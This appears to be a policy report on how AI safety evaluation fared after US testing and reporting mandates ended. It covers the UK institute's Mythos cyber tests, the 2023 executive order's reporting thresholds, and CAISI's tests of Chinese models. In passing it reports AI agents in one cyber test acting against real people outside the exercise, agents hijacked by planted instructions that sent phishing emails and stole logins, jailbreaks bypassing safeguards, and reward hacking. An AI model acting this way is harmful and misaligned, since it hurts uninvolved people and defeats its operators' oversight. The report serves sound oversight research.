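# What happens to AI safety evaluation when its government mandate disappears

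## What evaluation capacity is and what a mandate adds

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous or tends to behave dangerously. For instance, evaluators check whether a model can break into computer networks, help someone build a biological weapon or escape its operators' control. Most of this work is on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Testing a model before its public release is called pre-deployment evaluation.

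From 2023 the United States and the United Kingdom set up government bodies to do such testing, and AI companies promised to cooperate. Much of this arrangement rested on executive decisions and promises, which the people who made them, or their successors, can take back. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order under which the federal government required developers to report their safety tests. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked two developers to temporarily withhold new models from British testers. How much evaluation survives such a reversal depends on what the testers needed official backing for.

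### One test, from access to report

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (the UK institute) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US developer Anthropic. An outside tester first needs access, and only the developer can give access to an unreleased model. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but opened it to only about 50 companies, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

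The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of task that the testers then gave the model. In "capture-the-flag" challenges, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert level. No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025. These challenges test single skills, so the institute had also built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that this would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

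The last step is the report, which has to state only what the results support. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm in a real company. The institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access, but that nobody yet knew whether it could attack well-defended ones. It published the findings with basic security advice for organisations.

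Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the institute tested a newer version in May. It solved the same network in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved a second network that the earlier version had failed to solve. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but the April report no longer described the model that Anthropic had in May. A tester who gets access only once therefore soon has little to offer.

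Three groups do this work. Developers test their own models and publish the results in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Many also have a safety framework, a policy that sets out which risks they test for and what they will do if a model crosses a threshold. Government institutes test developers' models. Besides the British one, there is the US AI Safety Institute (the US institute), founded in 2023 inside the standards agency NIST, and other countries, including France and Japan, have similar bodies. Independent evaluators, such as the British firm Apollo Research, are separate from both government and the developer. Several national institutes and independent evaluators run their tests on the same software, Inspect, which the UK institute gives away (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

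### The six components

Evaluation capacity is the ability to test advanced AI models for risk. It has six components, and each can shrink in its own way.

| Component | What it covers | What counts as loss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | People who can design, run and interpret tests | They leave without equal replacements, or managers move them to other work |
| Money | Funds for salaries and computing | The budget falls, or stays level while tests grow more expensive |
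| Access to models | The chance to test a model, before or after release | The developer refuses, delivers later or offers a more restricted version |
| Scope | The range of risks under test | Testers drop a risk that models still pose |
| Publication | Results and methods that outsiders can read | Results reach only officials or the developer |
| Influence on decisions | Changes to a release, a safeguard or a policy because of a finding | Findings arrive too late, or nobody acts on them |

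The UK's AI Security Institute reports on its website that it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in funding per financial year, and priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Its work ranges from cyber attacks and the strength of safeguards to AI systems that copy themselves or manipulate people. The testing that President Trump ordered in June 2026 is much narrower. It concerns "covered frontier models", meaning those whose cyber capability passes a classified threshold.

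The White House finalised its framework for voluntary tests of AI models' hacking powers in August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), but chose not to release it, according to *AISN #79*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Under such a framework, government analysts could in principle test more models than before while the public learned nothing of the results.

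Influence is the hardest component to observe. The UK institute says that its access lets it support developers' safety decisions, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. Neither statement shows that a developer postponed a release or rebuilt a safeguard because of a finding, which would be better evidence of influence.

Because the components can change separately, a single verdict of "survived" or "collapsed" will usually mislead. The White House request of September 2026 interrupted the UK institute's early access to new models for 17 days but did not affect its payroll. Testing can also drop while the mandate is intact and no minister or company has withdrawn anything. In August 2026 the institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people outside the exercise. According to the AI Security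 Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and was ready to resume most of its testing only around 1 October.

### Four footings

A mandate is an official instruction or legal duty to report, test or be tested. Evaluation can also take place without one, by consent. In practice, evaluation has one or more of four bases, which differ in who can end the arrangement and how quickly.

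A statute is the slowest kind of mandate to undo. Only the legislature can repeal it, which normally takes months or years, although a court can strike it down sooner and a government can fail to enforce it or underfund the enforcing agency. In July 2026, a federal statutory duty to test had still only been proposed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions one bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require pre-deployment evaluation of certain models.

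An executive order lasts as long as a president wants it to. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The president's preferences also shape an order's contents. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a US law firm, Trump turned down a nearly identical draft of the June 2026 order less than two weeks before he signed the final version. The draft gave the government 90 days of early access to a model, and the final version gives it up to 30. Britain's nearest counterpart to an executive order is a ministerial decision. The UK institute is part of a government department, so ministers can change its remit without passing a law.

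Under a voluntary agreement, a developer lets a government body test its models although no law requires it to. Either side can withdraw, and a developer can do so unannounced by not delivering its next model. The memoranda that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the US institute in August 2024 were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The UK government's broader *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is also described in its text as "voluntary, not legally binding".

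Outsiders can also interrupt a voluntary agreement. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) relayed a Politico report that the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies had tested them. According to Kelly, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. The UK institute has no legal power to make developers submit their models.

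A public pledge is weaker still, because no counterparty has a signed agreement to test particular models. The company can drop its pledge at any time, though doing so may cause some embarrassment. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page text that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

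The June 2026 order required federal agencies to build a testing framework but lets developers decline to take part, so either the president or a developer can end a given test. Developers may not be entirely free to decline, however. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine wonder whether officials will use the review period to extract concessions, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has already required Anthropic to suspend access to one model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company that has had to do this may find it hard to refuse a voluntary test.

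### A duty to report and a duty to be tested

Government testing of AI models was not compulsory before the January 2025 revocation, although accounts of the revocation can give the impression that it was. Section 4.2 of the 2023 order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of very large models to give the government "information, reports, or records", including the results of the developers' own tests (Federal Register, 2023). The order did not require developers to submit a model to the US institute.

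If Mythos Preview had appeared under only such a reporting duty, officials would have received Anthropic's own cyber results, from tests that Anthropic had chosen or that followed federal guidelines. They could not have tested the model on "The Last Ones" themselves. A duty to be tested would have let them do so even without Anthropic's consent, while a voluntary agreement lets them do so only as long as the developer consents.

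Reporting has strengths too, though. The 2023 order covered planned training runs, before there was a model to test, and it applied to every developer above a set amount of computing power. The 2024 agreements covered two companies and, as the Congressional Research Service observes, did not let the public see the testing.

The US institute got its models through those agreements. Under them, it was to receive access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's August 2024 announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Revoking the order did not cancel the agreements. The institute, by then renamed, later renegotiated both to suit the Trump administration's priorities and in May 2026 added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft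 and xAI*. But the revocation did take away the institute's stated purpose, because NIST had presented the institute as a product of the order and its evaluations as a way to advance the order's aims.

"The mandate disappeared" thus describes quite different events. For the federal reporting rule, it means that the basis for a legal duty on companies ended. The US institute lost presidential backing, but its agreements remained in place. The UK's AI Security Institute never had a legal duty on developers behind it and is not asking for one. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) disclaims any wish to "mandate requirements for frontier developers". The institute relies on goodwill from the companies, and now also from Washington, and it can lose that goodwill. Where companies have only made pledges, the phrase means that a pledge has lapsed, without any change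 in the law.

A mandate on developers extends evaluation to companies that would never volunteer, and it makes access harder to withdraw. It does not by itself supply people who can run the tests. The June 2026 order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear how agencies would pay for some of the work.

### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- July 2023: Leading AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
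- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which includes the reporting duty.
- November 2023: The UK government establishes its AI Safety Institute.
- May 2024: AI companies make further safety commitments at a summit in Seoul.
- 29 August 2024: The US institute announces testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110.
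- February 2025: The UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- June 2025: The US institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- May 2026: CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on voluntary testing of covered frontier models.
- August 2026: The White House finalises the testing framework and keeps it from the public.
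- August 2026: The UK institute reports an incident in its own cyber testing and pauses its riskiest evaluations.
- 24 September 2026: Politico reports the White House request to withhold new models from the UK institute; access returns after 17 days.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- October 2026: CAISI appears in official pages as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

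## The federal reporting rule revoked in January 2025

From January 2024 to January 2025, section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 required developers of the most powerful AI models to report to the federal government. This is the clearest case of an evaluation mandate that ended, because the president revoked it with a single signature and no other federal requirement had replaced it by mid-2026.

### What developers had to report

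Executive orders mostly instruct officials. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* points out that this one also placed obligations directly on companies. To impose them, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. The Commerce Department explained in the Federal Register (2024) that Section 705 lets the president demand reports from companies, including for studies of whether American industry can support the country's defence.

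The duty covered developers of "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), work across many contexts, and perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyber attacks, and evading human control. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block these uses.

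The order, as published in the Federal Register, required developers to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the finished model's weights (the parameters, which a thief could use to run the model) and how they protected those weights. Finally, they had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour, and describe what they had done in response.

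NIST was supposed to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, developers had to report any red-team testing they had conducted on four subjects: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Under this interim wording, a developer that had never tested its model for help with biological weapons had nothing to report on that subject.

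### The computing thresholds

The order covered planned training, when a model's capabilities can't yet be measured. In practice, reporting therefore depended on the amount of computation, which a developer can estimate in advance. The threshold was 10^26 arithmetic operations over the whole of a model's training. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, it was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters also had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power if it was in one data centre, had fast internal networking and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. The Commerce Department could revise all these figures.

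Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model on a cluster of exactly that size, which sustains 40% of its theoretical speed, or 4 × 10^19 operations per second. A 20-day run would use about 6.9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the reporting threshold, while a 30-day run would exceed it with about 1.04 × 10^26. If the training data were mainly biological sequences, the run would cross the lower threshold for such models after about 42 minutes.

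The answer also depends on how the developer counts operations. A common step in AI training multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and the Commerce Department later proposed to count this as two operations. A developer that counted it as one would put the 30-day run at about 5.2 × 10^25, well under the reporting threshold. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software companies, told the department that several calculation methods were in use and that the rule needed a consistent baseline.

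In September 2024 the department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that the model threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". The reporting requirement was therefore mostly a way to learn about the next generation of models.

### The proposal for quarterly reports

In January 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told an audience at Stanford that the government would use the Defense Production Act to learn about large training projects and their safety testing, according to Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). The department began with a single survey, which its Bureau of Industry and Security issued on 26 January. Companies that it had identified as developing or planning such models had to answer.

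On 11 September 2024 the bureau proposed making the reporting quarterly. A company would email the bureau if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months of the notice's due date. The bureau would then send detailed questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days. The company would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to respond to follow-up questions.

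The questions would cover the order's three subjects (training, weights and red-team results) and other information about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security. A company with nothing further to report would confirm this for seven quarters and could then stop. The bureau left models trained on biological data to a separate survey.

The Biden administration had about three months to finish the rule after public comments closed on 11 October 2024, but it did not finish it. The proposal would have added section 702.7 to the federal regulations on industrial surveys. On 20 July 2026, that part still ended at section 702.6 in eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's online edition of those regulations.

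### What the government is known to have received

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) states that companies had notified the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. It does not name the companies or give the number of reports. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) contains nearly the same sentence, so it adds no independent evidence.

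Section 705 forbids officials to publish what companies submit under it unless the president decides that withholding the information would harm national defence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025) observed that the public knew little about how the exchanges had worked. The reporting duty may have had influence, but public evidence does not show whether any report led an official to question a developer's safeguards or led a developer to change a release.

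The government was also relying on the companies' own accounts. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the think tank IAPS proposed adding a voluntary channel for reports from company staff and third parties. Officials could have compared these reports with a developer's answers.

### The revocation and the order three days later

On 20 January 2025, President Trump cancelled 78 orders and memoranda, including Executive Order 14110, on subjects from immigration to drug prices. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) gave no reason specific to AI. It also instructed two senior White House advisers to review the government's actions under the cancelled orders and to rescind, replace or amend them where appropriate.

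On 23 January the president signed a second order, number 14179, which dealt only with AI. The White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) already refers to the Biden order as "revoked", so the new order mainly targeted actions already taken under it. Advisers had to identify any of these regulations, policies or other actions that might obstruct "America's global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind them as the law allowed, and grant every available exemption until those changes could be made. The order also called for an AI action plan within 180 days.

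The revocation ended the president's instruction to collect reports, and with it developers' continuing duty to report. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) described the effect as immediate. The proposed quarterly rule also lost its purpose, and because it had never taken effect, the new administration had no regulation to repeal.

A final reporting rule would have been harder to remove. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, an export regulation that also used a computing threshold, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but a year later it was still legally in effect, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A final reporting rule might also have remained in effect without being enforced. Companies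 would then have had to consider that a later administration could enforce it.

### What survived

The power to demand information survived the revocation because it comes from the Defense Production Act. A 2012 order, which President Trump left in place, delegates that power to the Commerce Department. The Bureau of Industry and Security cites section 705 of the Act and its own survey regulations, rather than the Biden order, as the authority for its mandatory surveys. As long as the Act is in force, the department could in principle send AI developers another survey without a new executive order, but the president does not want the information.

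President Trump's January 2025 order also removed a neighbouring instruction in section 4.2, which required the department to draft rules making American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. That instruction relied on a national emergency over cyber attacks that President Obama had declared in 2015. President Trump removed the instruction but kept the emergency, informing Congress in March 2025 that it "remains in effect".

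The studies that the Biden order had prompted across federal agencies also survived its revocation. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that they were complete and available "for everyone to build on". The US institute and its separate testing agreements remained as well.

By mid-2026, no new federal duty to report test results had replaced the old one. The June 2026 order relies on voluntary testing and does not mention a national "reporting and disclosure standard" for AI models, although six months earlier the administration had listed one among the ideas it would explore, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. American developers' reporting duties now come from states.

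### The arguments for revocation and the replies

Industry groups had complained about the burden before the revocation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that each report would need input from computing infrastructure, model development, testing, customer demand forecasting and legal teams, and it asked for annual reports instead. SIIA wanted the bureau to ask only for information critical to national security. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and communications companies, found the definition of a "training run" unclear and objected that companies might have to report the same cluster in detail repeatedly.

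The bureau estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents together. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work. The Chamber's list of teams suggests that the estimate may be low, but even several times as much would be a small burden for a company that can afford 10^26 operations. These complaints support a narrower or less frequent report, but they are a weak reason to abolish reporting.

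Among supporters of the revocation, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen warned that the United States would "hamstring" itself with onerous regulations while China moved ahead. Trump's campaign platform said the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. But section 4.2 did not require developers to get approval before training or releasing a model. Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of the AI company Scale, was optimistic about the new administration, but he declined to say which parts of the order had been harmful and strongly agreed with some of it. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, took the repeal as a sign that Trump cared less about the safety of advanced systems.

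The more serious objection is legal. A critical paper from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, describes the order as a response to broad "societal harms" such as discrimination and job losses, and notes that its testing and reporting requirements drew on a Cold War national defence law. On this view, the president used a defence law to supervise commercial products that Congress had never chosen to regulate.

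The bureau replied that the armed forces' suppliers were already building AI into aircraft, signals equipment and cyber defences, so the government needed to know which models existed, how reliable they were and whether an enemy could steal or manipulate them. Section 705 explicitly allows studies of industry, which gave the one-off survey of January 2024 a fairly firm legal basis. An open-ended duty to report safety tests every quarter stretches the idea of an industry study further, and the revocation left unsettled whether section 705 allows it.

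Critics also doubted that computing power was the right trigger. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. The computing power used to train a model is a weak indicator of what the model can do. A developer with better methods could build a dangerous model below the threshold, while another could use 10^26 operations to train a harmless one.

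LawAI, a legal research institute, accepts that computing power is an imperfect measure but defends it as an "excellent initial filter", best combined with tests of what a model can do. The Biden order partly did this by asking developers for their test results on models above its computing threshold. The June 2026 order's classified cyber threshold is more closely tied to risk, but no one can know whether a model meets it without testing the model, which is impossible when the training run is only planned.

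## The US AI Safety Institute after the revocation

The revocation ended the reporting duty but left the US institute open. Fortune (2025) made this distinction in February 2025, but called the institute "effectively done for anyway" because the administration was about to dismiss hundreds of people at NIST. By May 2026, the institute had a new name, a narrower list of subjects, and testing agreements with five developers, up from the two it had announced in 2024.

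### What the institute had in January 2025

In early 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce named Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director and Elham Tabassi as its first chief technology officer (*U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). They were to develop tests and guidelines, but had no power to inspect a company or delay a release.

The institute got access to models through its August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST, these also provided for joint research on how to evaluate models and reduce their risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) revealed a previously undisclosed third agreement, a memorandum that Musk's AI company, xAI, had signed with the institute under the Biden administration.

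The institute had presidential backing beyond Executive Order 14110. Axios (2025) reported that President Biden had made it the government's "primary" contact for developers who volunteered their models for testing. The new administration revoked the order but only put that instruction under review.

By then the institute had tested two models jointly with its British counterpart before their release. The first was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes separate but complementary tests in four areas: biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. The American results were mixed:

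- The model solved 13 of 40 public cybersecurity challenges. The best comparison model solved 14.
- On tasks in which an AI agent had to improve another AI model, it averaged 57% of the best human improvement, compared with 48% for the best comparison model.
- It mostly scored well below human experts on multiple-choice questions about biological research, but with access to bioinformatics software it sometimes beat them.
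- Publicly available jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse) got past its safeguards in most cases.

The second model was OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024. It solved 18 of the same 40 challenges, including three cryptography problems that no comparison model solved. It scored 48% on the tasks of improving another AI model, about the same as the best comparison model. The tested version had trouble using software tools, so the testers adapted their set-up and warned that a better-prepared version might score higher.

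NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* also credits specialists from the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, for help with the cyber tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security for help with biology. Although a developer could have run the 40 public challenges itself, it could not easily have hired those specialists.

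In both cases the institutes gave their findings to the developer before release. They called the findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. Neither report mentions any change the developer made as a result. The US institute's influence on decisions was therefore unproven even before President Trump took office, which makes it hard to say how much influence it later lost.

### How many people the institute lost

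Kelly left on 5 February 2025, sixteen days after the revocation. In a LinkedIn post that Insurance Journal (2025) quoted, she wrote that the institute's mission "remains vital to the future of AI innovation".

The following week, Vice President JD Vance led the American delegation to an AI summit in Paris. The administration had cancelled trips by the institute's staff and other Commerce and Homeland Security officials, according to Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025). Less than three months earlier, the United States had hosted a meeting in San Francisco, the first for an international network of AI safety institutes.

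Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025), the 19 February report behind Fortune's verdict, said that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people and described the institute as "gutted". The institute looked vulnerable because most of its employees were probationary, meaning recent hires with little job protection. But Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025), published the same day, cautioned that officials had not made a final decision on the scope of the planned cuts.

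On 3 March the Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary employees at NIST, about 15% of the planned dismissals and 2% of the agency's roughly 3,400 staff. Route Fifty's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees, including CHIPS staff* (2025) and Axios (2025) both report that 42 of the 73 had jobs connected with the CHIPS Act, the law that subsidises American semiconductor manufacturing. Axios also reported that none of the 73 were technical staff.

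Four days earlier, Axios' sources had said that all the institute's employees had technical expertise. If both reports are right, the March dismissals removed nobody from the institute. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* later reported that the institute had "narrowly" dodged major cuts, which fits this reading. However, the evidence comes from anonymous sources and covers only dismissals. Kelly is the only person these reports identify as having left the institute, and they give no count of other resignations.

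Axios attributed the escape to pushback from Congress, support in the technology industry and the staff's technical skills. The Republican senators Todd Young, Mike Rounds and Jerry Moran were among those who objected to deep cuts at NIST. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, disagreed. His spokesperson said committee Republicans saw the institute as built on an "alarmist notion that AI is 'unsafe'". In 2024 Cruz had blocked Young's Future of AI Innovation Act, one of the bills meant to establish the institute in law.

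The institute also kept its access to models during these weeks. In late February Axios reported that it was still working on national security questions with frontier models and that no company had withdrawn. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it mentioned that both the American and British institutes had tested the model before release. It was unclear whether xAI had offered its new model, Grok 3, for testing.

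### The renaming of June 2025

The administration first considered calling the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, and an early draft of the press release gave it largely the same responsibilities as before. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a name without the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

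The duties in the same statement changed less than this language suggests. CAISI stayed inside NIST and would still make voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate their models, write guidelines and coordinate testing with other agencies. It also remained the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, close to the role President Biden had given it.

Other parts of the old programme disappeared. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reports that in March 2024 Kelly described the institute's work as reducing the risks of models and watermarking content so that people could tell synthetic material from real. Lutnick's list does not include watermarking. Under Kelly, the institute had also worked with allied governments on a level playing field for companies. Its successor was to defend American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American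 technologies by foreign governments".

The range of risks narrowed as well. CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". In November 2024 the institute had also planned work on nuclear and radiological security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, and the joint tests had measured how well a model could improve other AI models. None of these subjects is on the 2025 list. The phrase "such as" allows for other risks, but a director with little money would reasonably start with the three the secretary named.

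Most of the additions concerned foreign AI. CAISI was to assess the capabilities of adversaries' systems, how widely people were adopting them, and the state of international competition. It was also to look for backdoors (hidden ways to make a system misbehave) and for foreign influence spread through such systems.

Supporters emphasised continuity. Writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), MacKenzie saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. This describes the testing fairly but the institute's purpose less convincingly, because CAISI now had to promote American AI as well as examine it.

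CAISI's work was broader than the June statement described. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan gave it seventeen tasks. NIST's December 2025 *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists projects on attacks against AI agents, political bias in foreign models and AI's effect on people's productivity. In September 2026, CAISI's agent security team was assessing "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. Safety researchers study the same problem, so some safety work had continued as security work.

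### Evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI published its first large comparison on 30 September 2025. It tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks included public ones and private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies. The main results appear in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*:

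- The gap in performance was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5 mini.
- Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.
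- With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates", and the evaluation does support an American lead. However, NIST's summary gives the hijacking result only as a ratio, without the underlying rates. The 8% figure also does not mean that American safeguards had become reliable, since the same institute had bypassed Claude's in most cases ten months earlier, using different tests.

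NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a shorter report published in December 2025, covered a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The model agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, so a tester working only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

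The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, used nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Six of the benchmarks show the pattern.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
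| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting software tools in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract reasoning puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

V4 nearly matched the American models on well-known public tests of science and mathematics. It fell far behind on PortBench and the semi-private reasoning puzzles, whose tasks were less likely to have been in its training data. V4 was level with American models about two months old according to DeepSeek's own figures, but CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

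To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing, item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI estimated both values from the results and converted ability to a scale on which every 200 points triple the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap implies that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time.

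NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* also describes precautions against bias. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one test to check that it was running the model correctly. Awkwardly for the administration, V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Seven months earlier, CAISI had reported a cost advantage for the American side. Its publication of the reversal suggests that the instruction to study foreign rivals had not dictated the results.

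The three reports cover only models that anyone could download, so CAISI could test them without an agreement with DeepSeek or Moonshot. The reports show that its staff could still do careful work and publish it, but they reveal little about its access to unreleased American models.

### More than 40 evaluations and five agreements

The evidence on that access is more limited. NIST's 5 May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, is the source of the widely repeated figure that CAISI had completed "more than 40" evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

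The total of 40 may include more than tests before release, because the preceding sentence in the announcement refers both to evaluations before release and to "post-deployment assessment and other research". NIST did not list the evaluations or say how many concerned American models or whether the count included the joint tests of 2024. Outsiders can read only a small part of this work, and in June 2026 the administration restricted publication further.

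The same announcement added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the existing partners, Anthropic and OpenAI. However, xAI had already signed an unannounced memorandum under President Biden.

Two details suggest that CAISI's access had deepened since 2024. Developers "frequently" gave it models with reduced or no safeguards, which lets testers measure what a model can do rather than how often it refuses. The agreements also allowed testing in classified environments, although Lutnick's June 2025 statement had assigned CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations.

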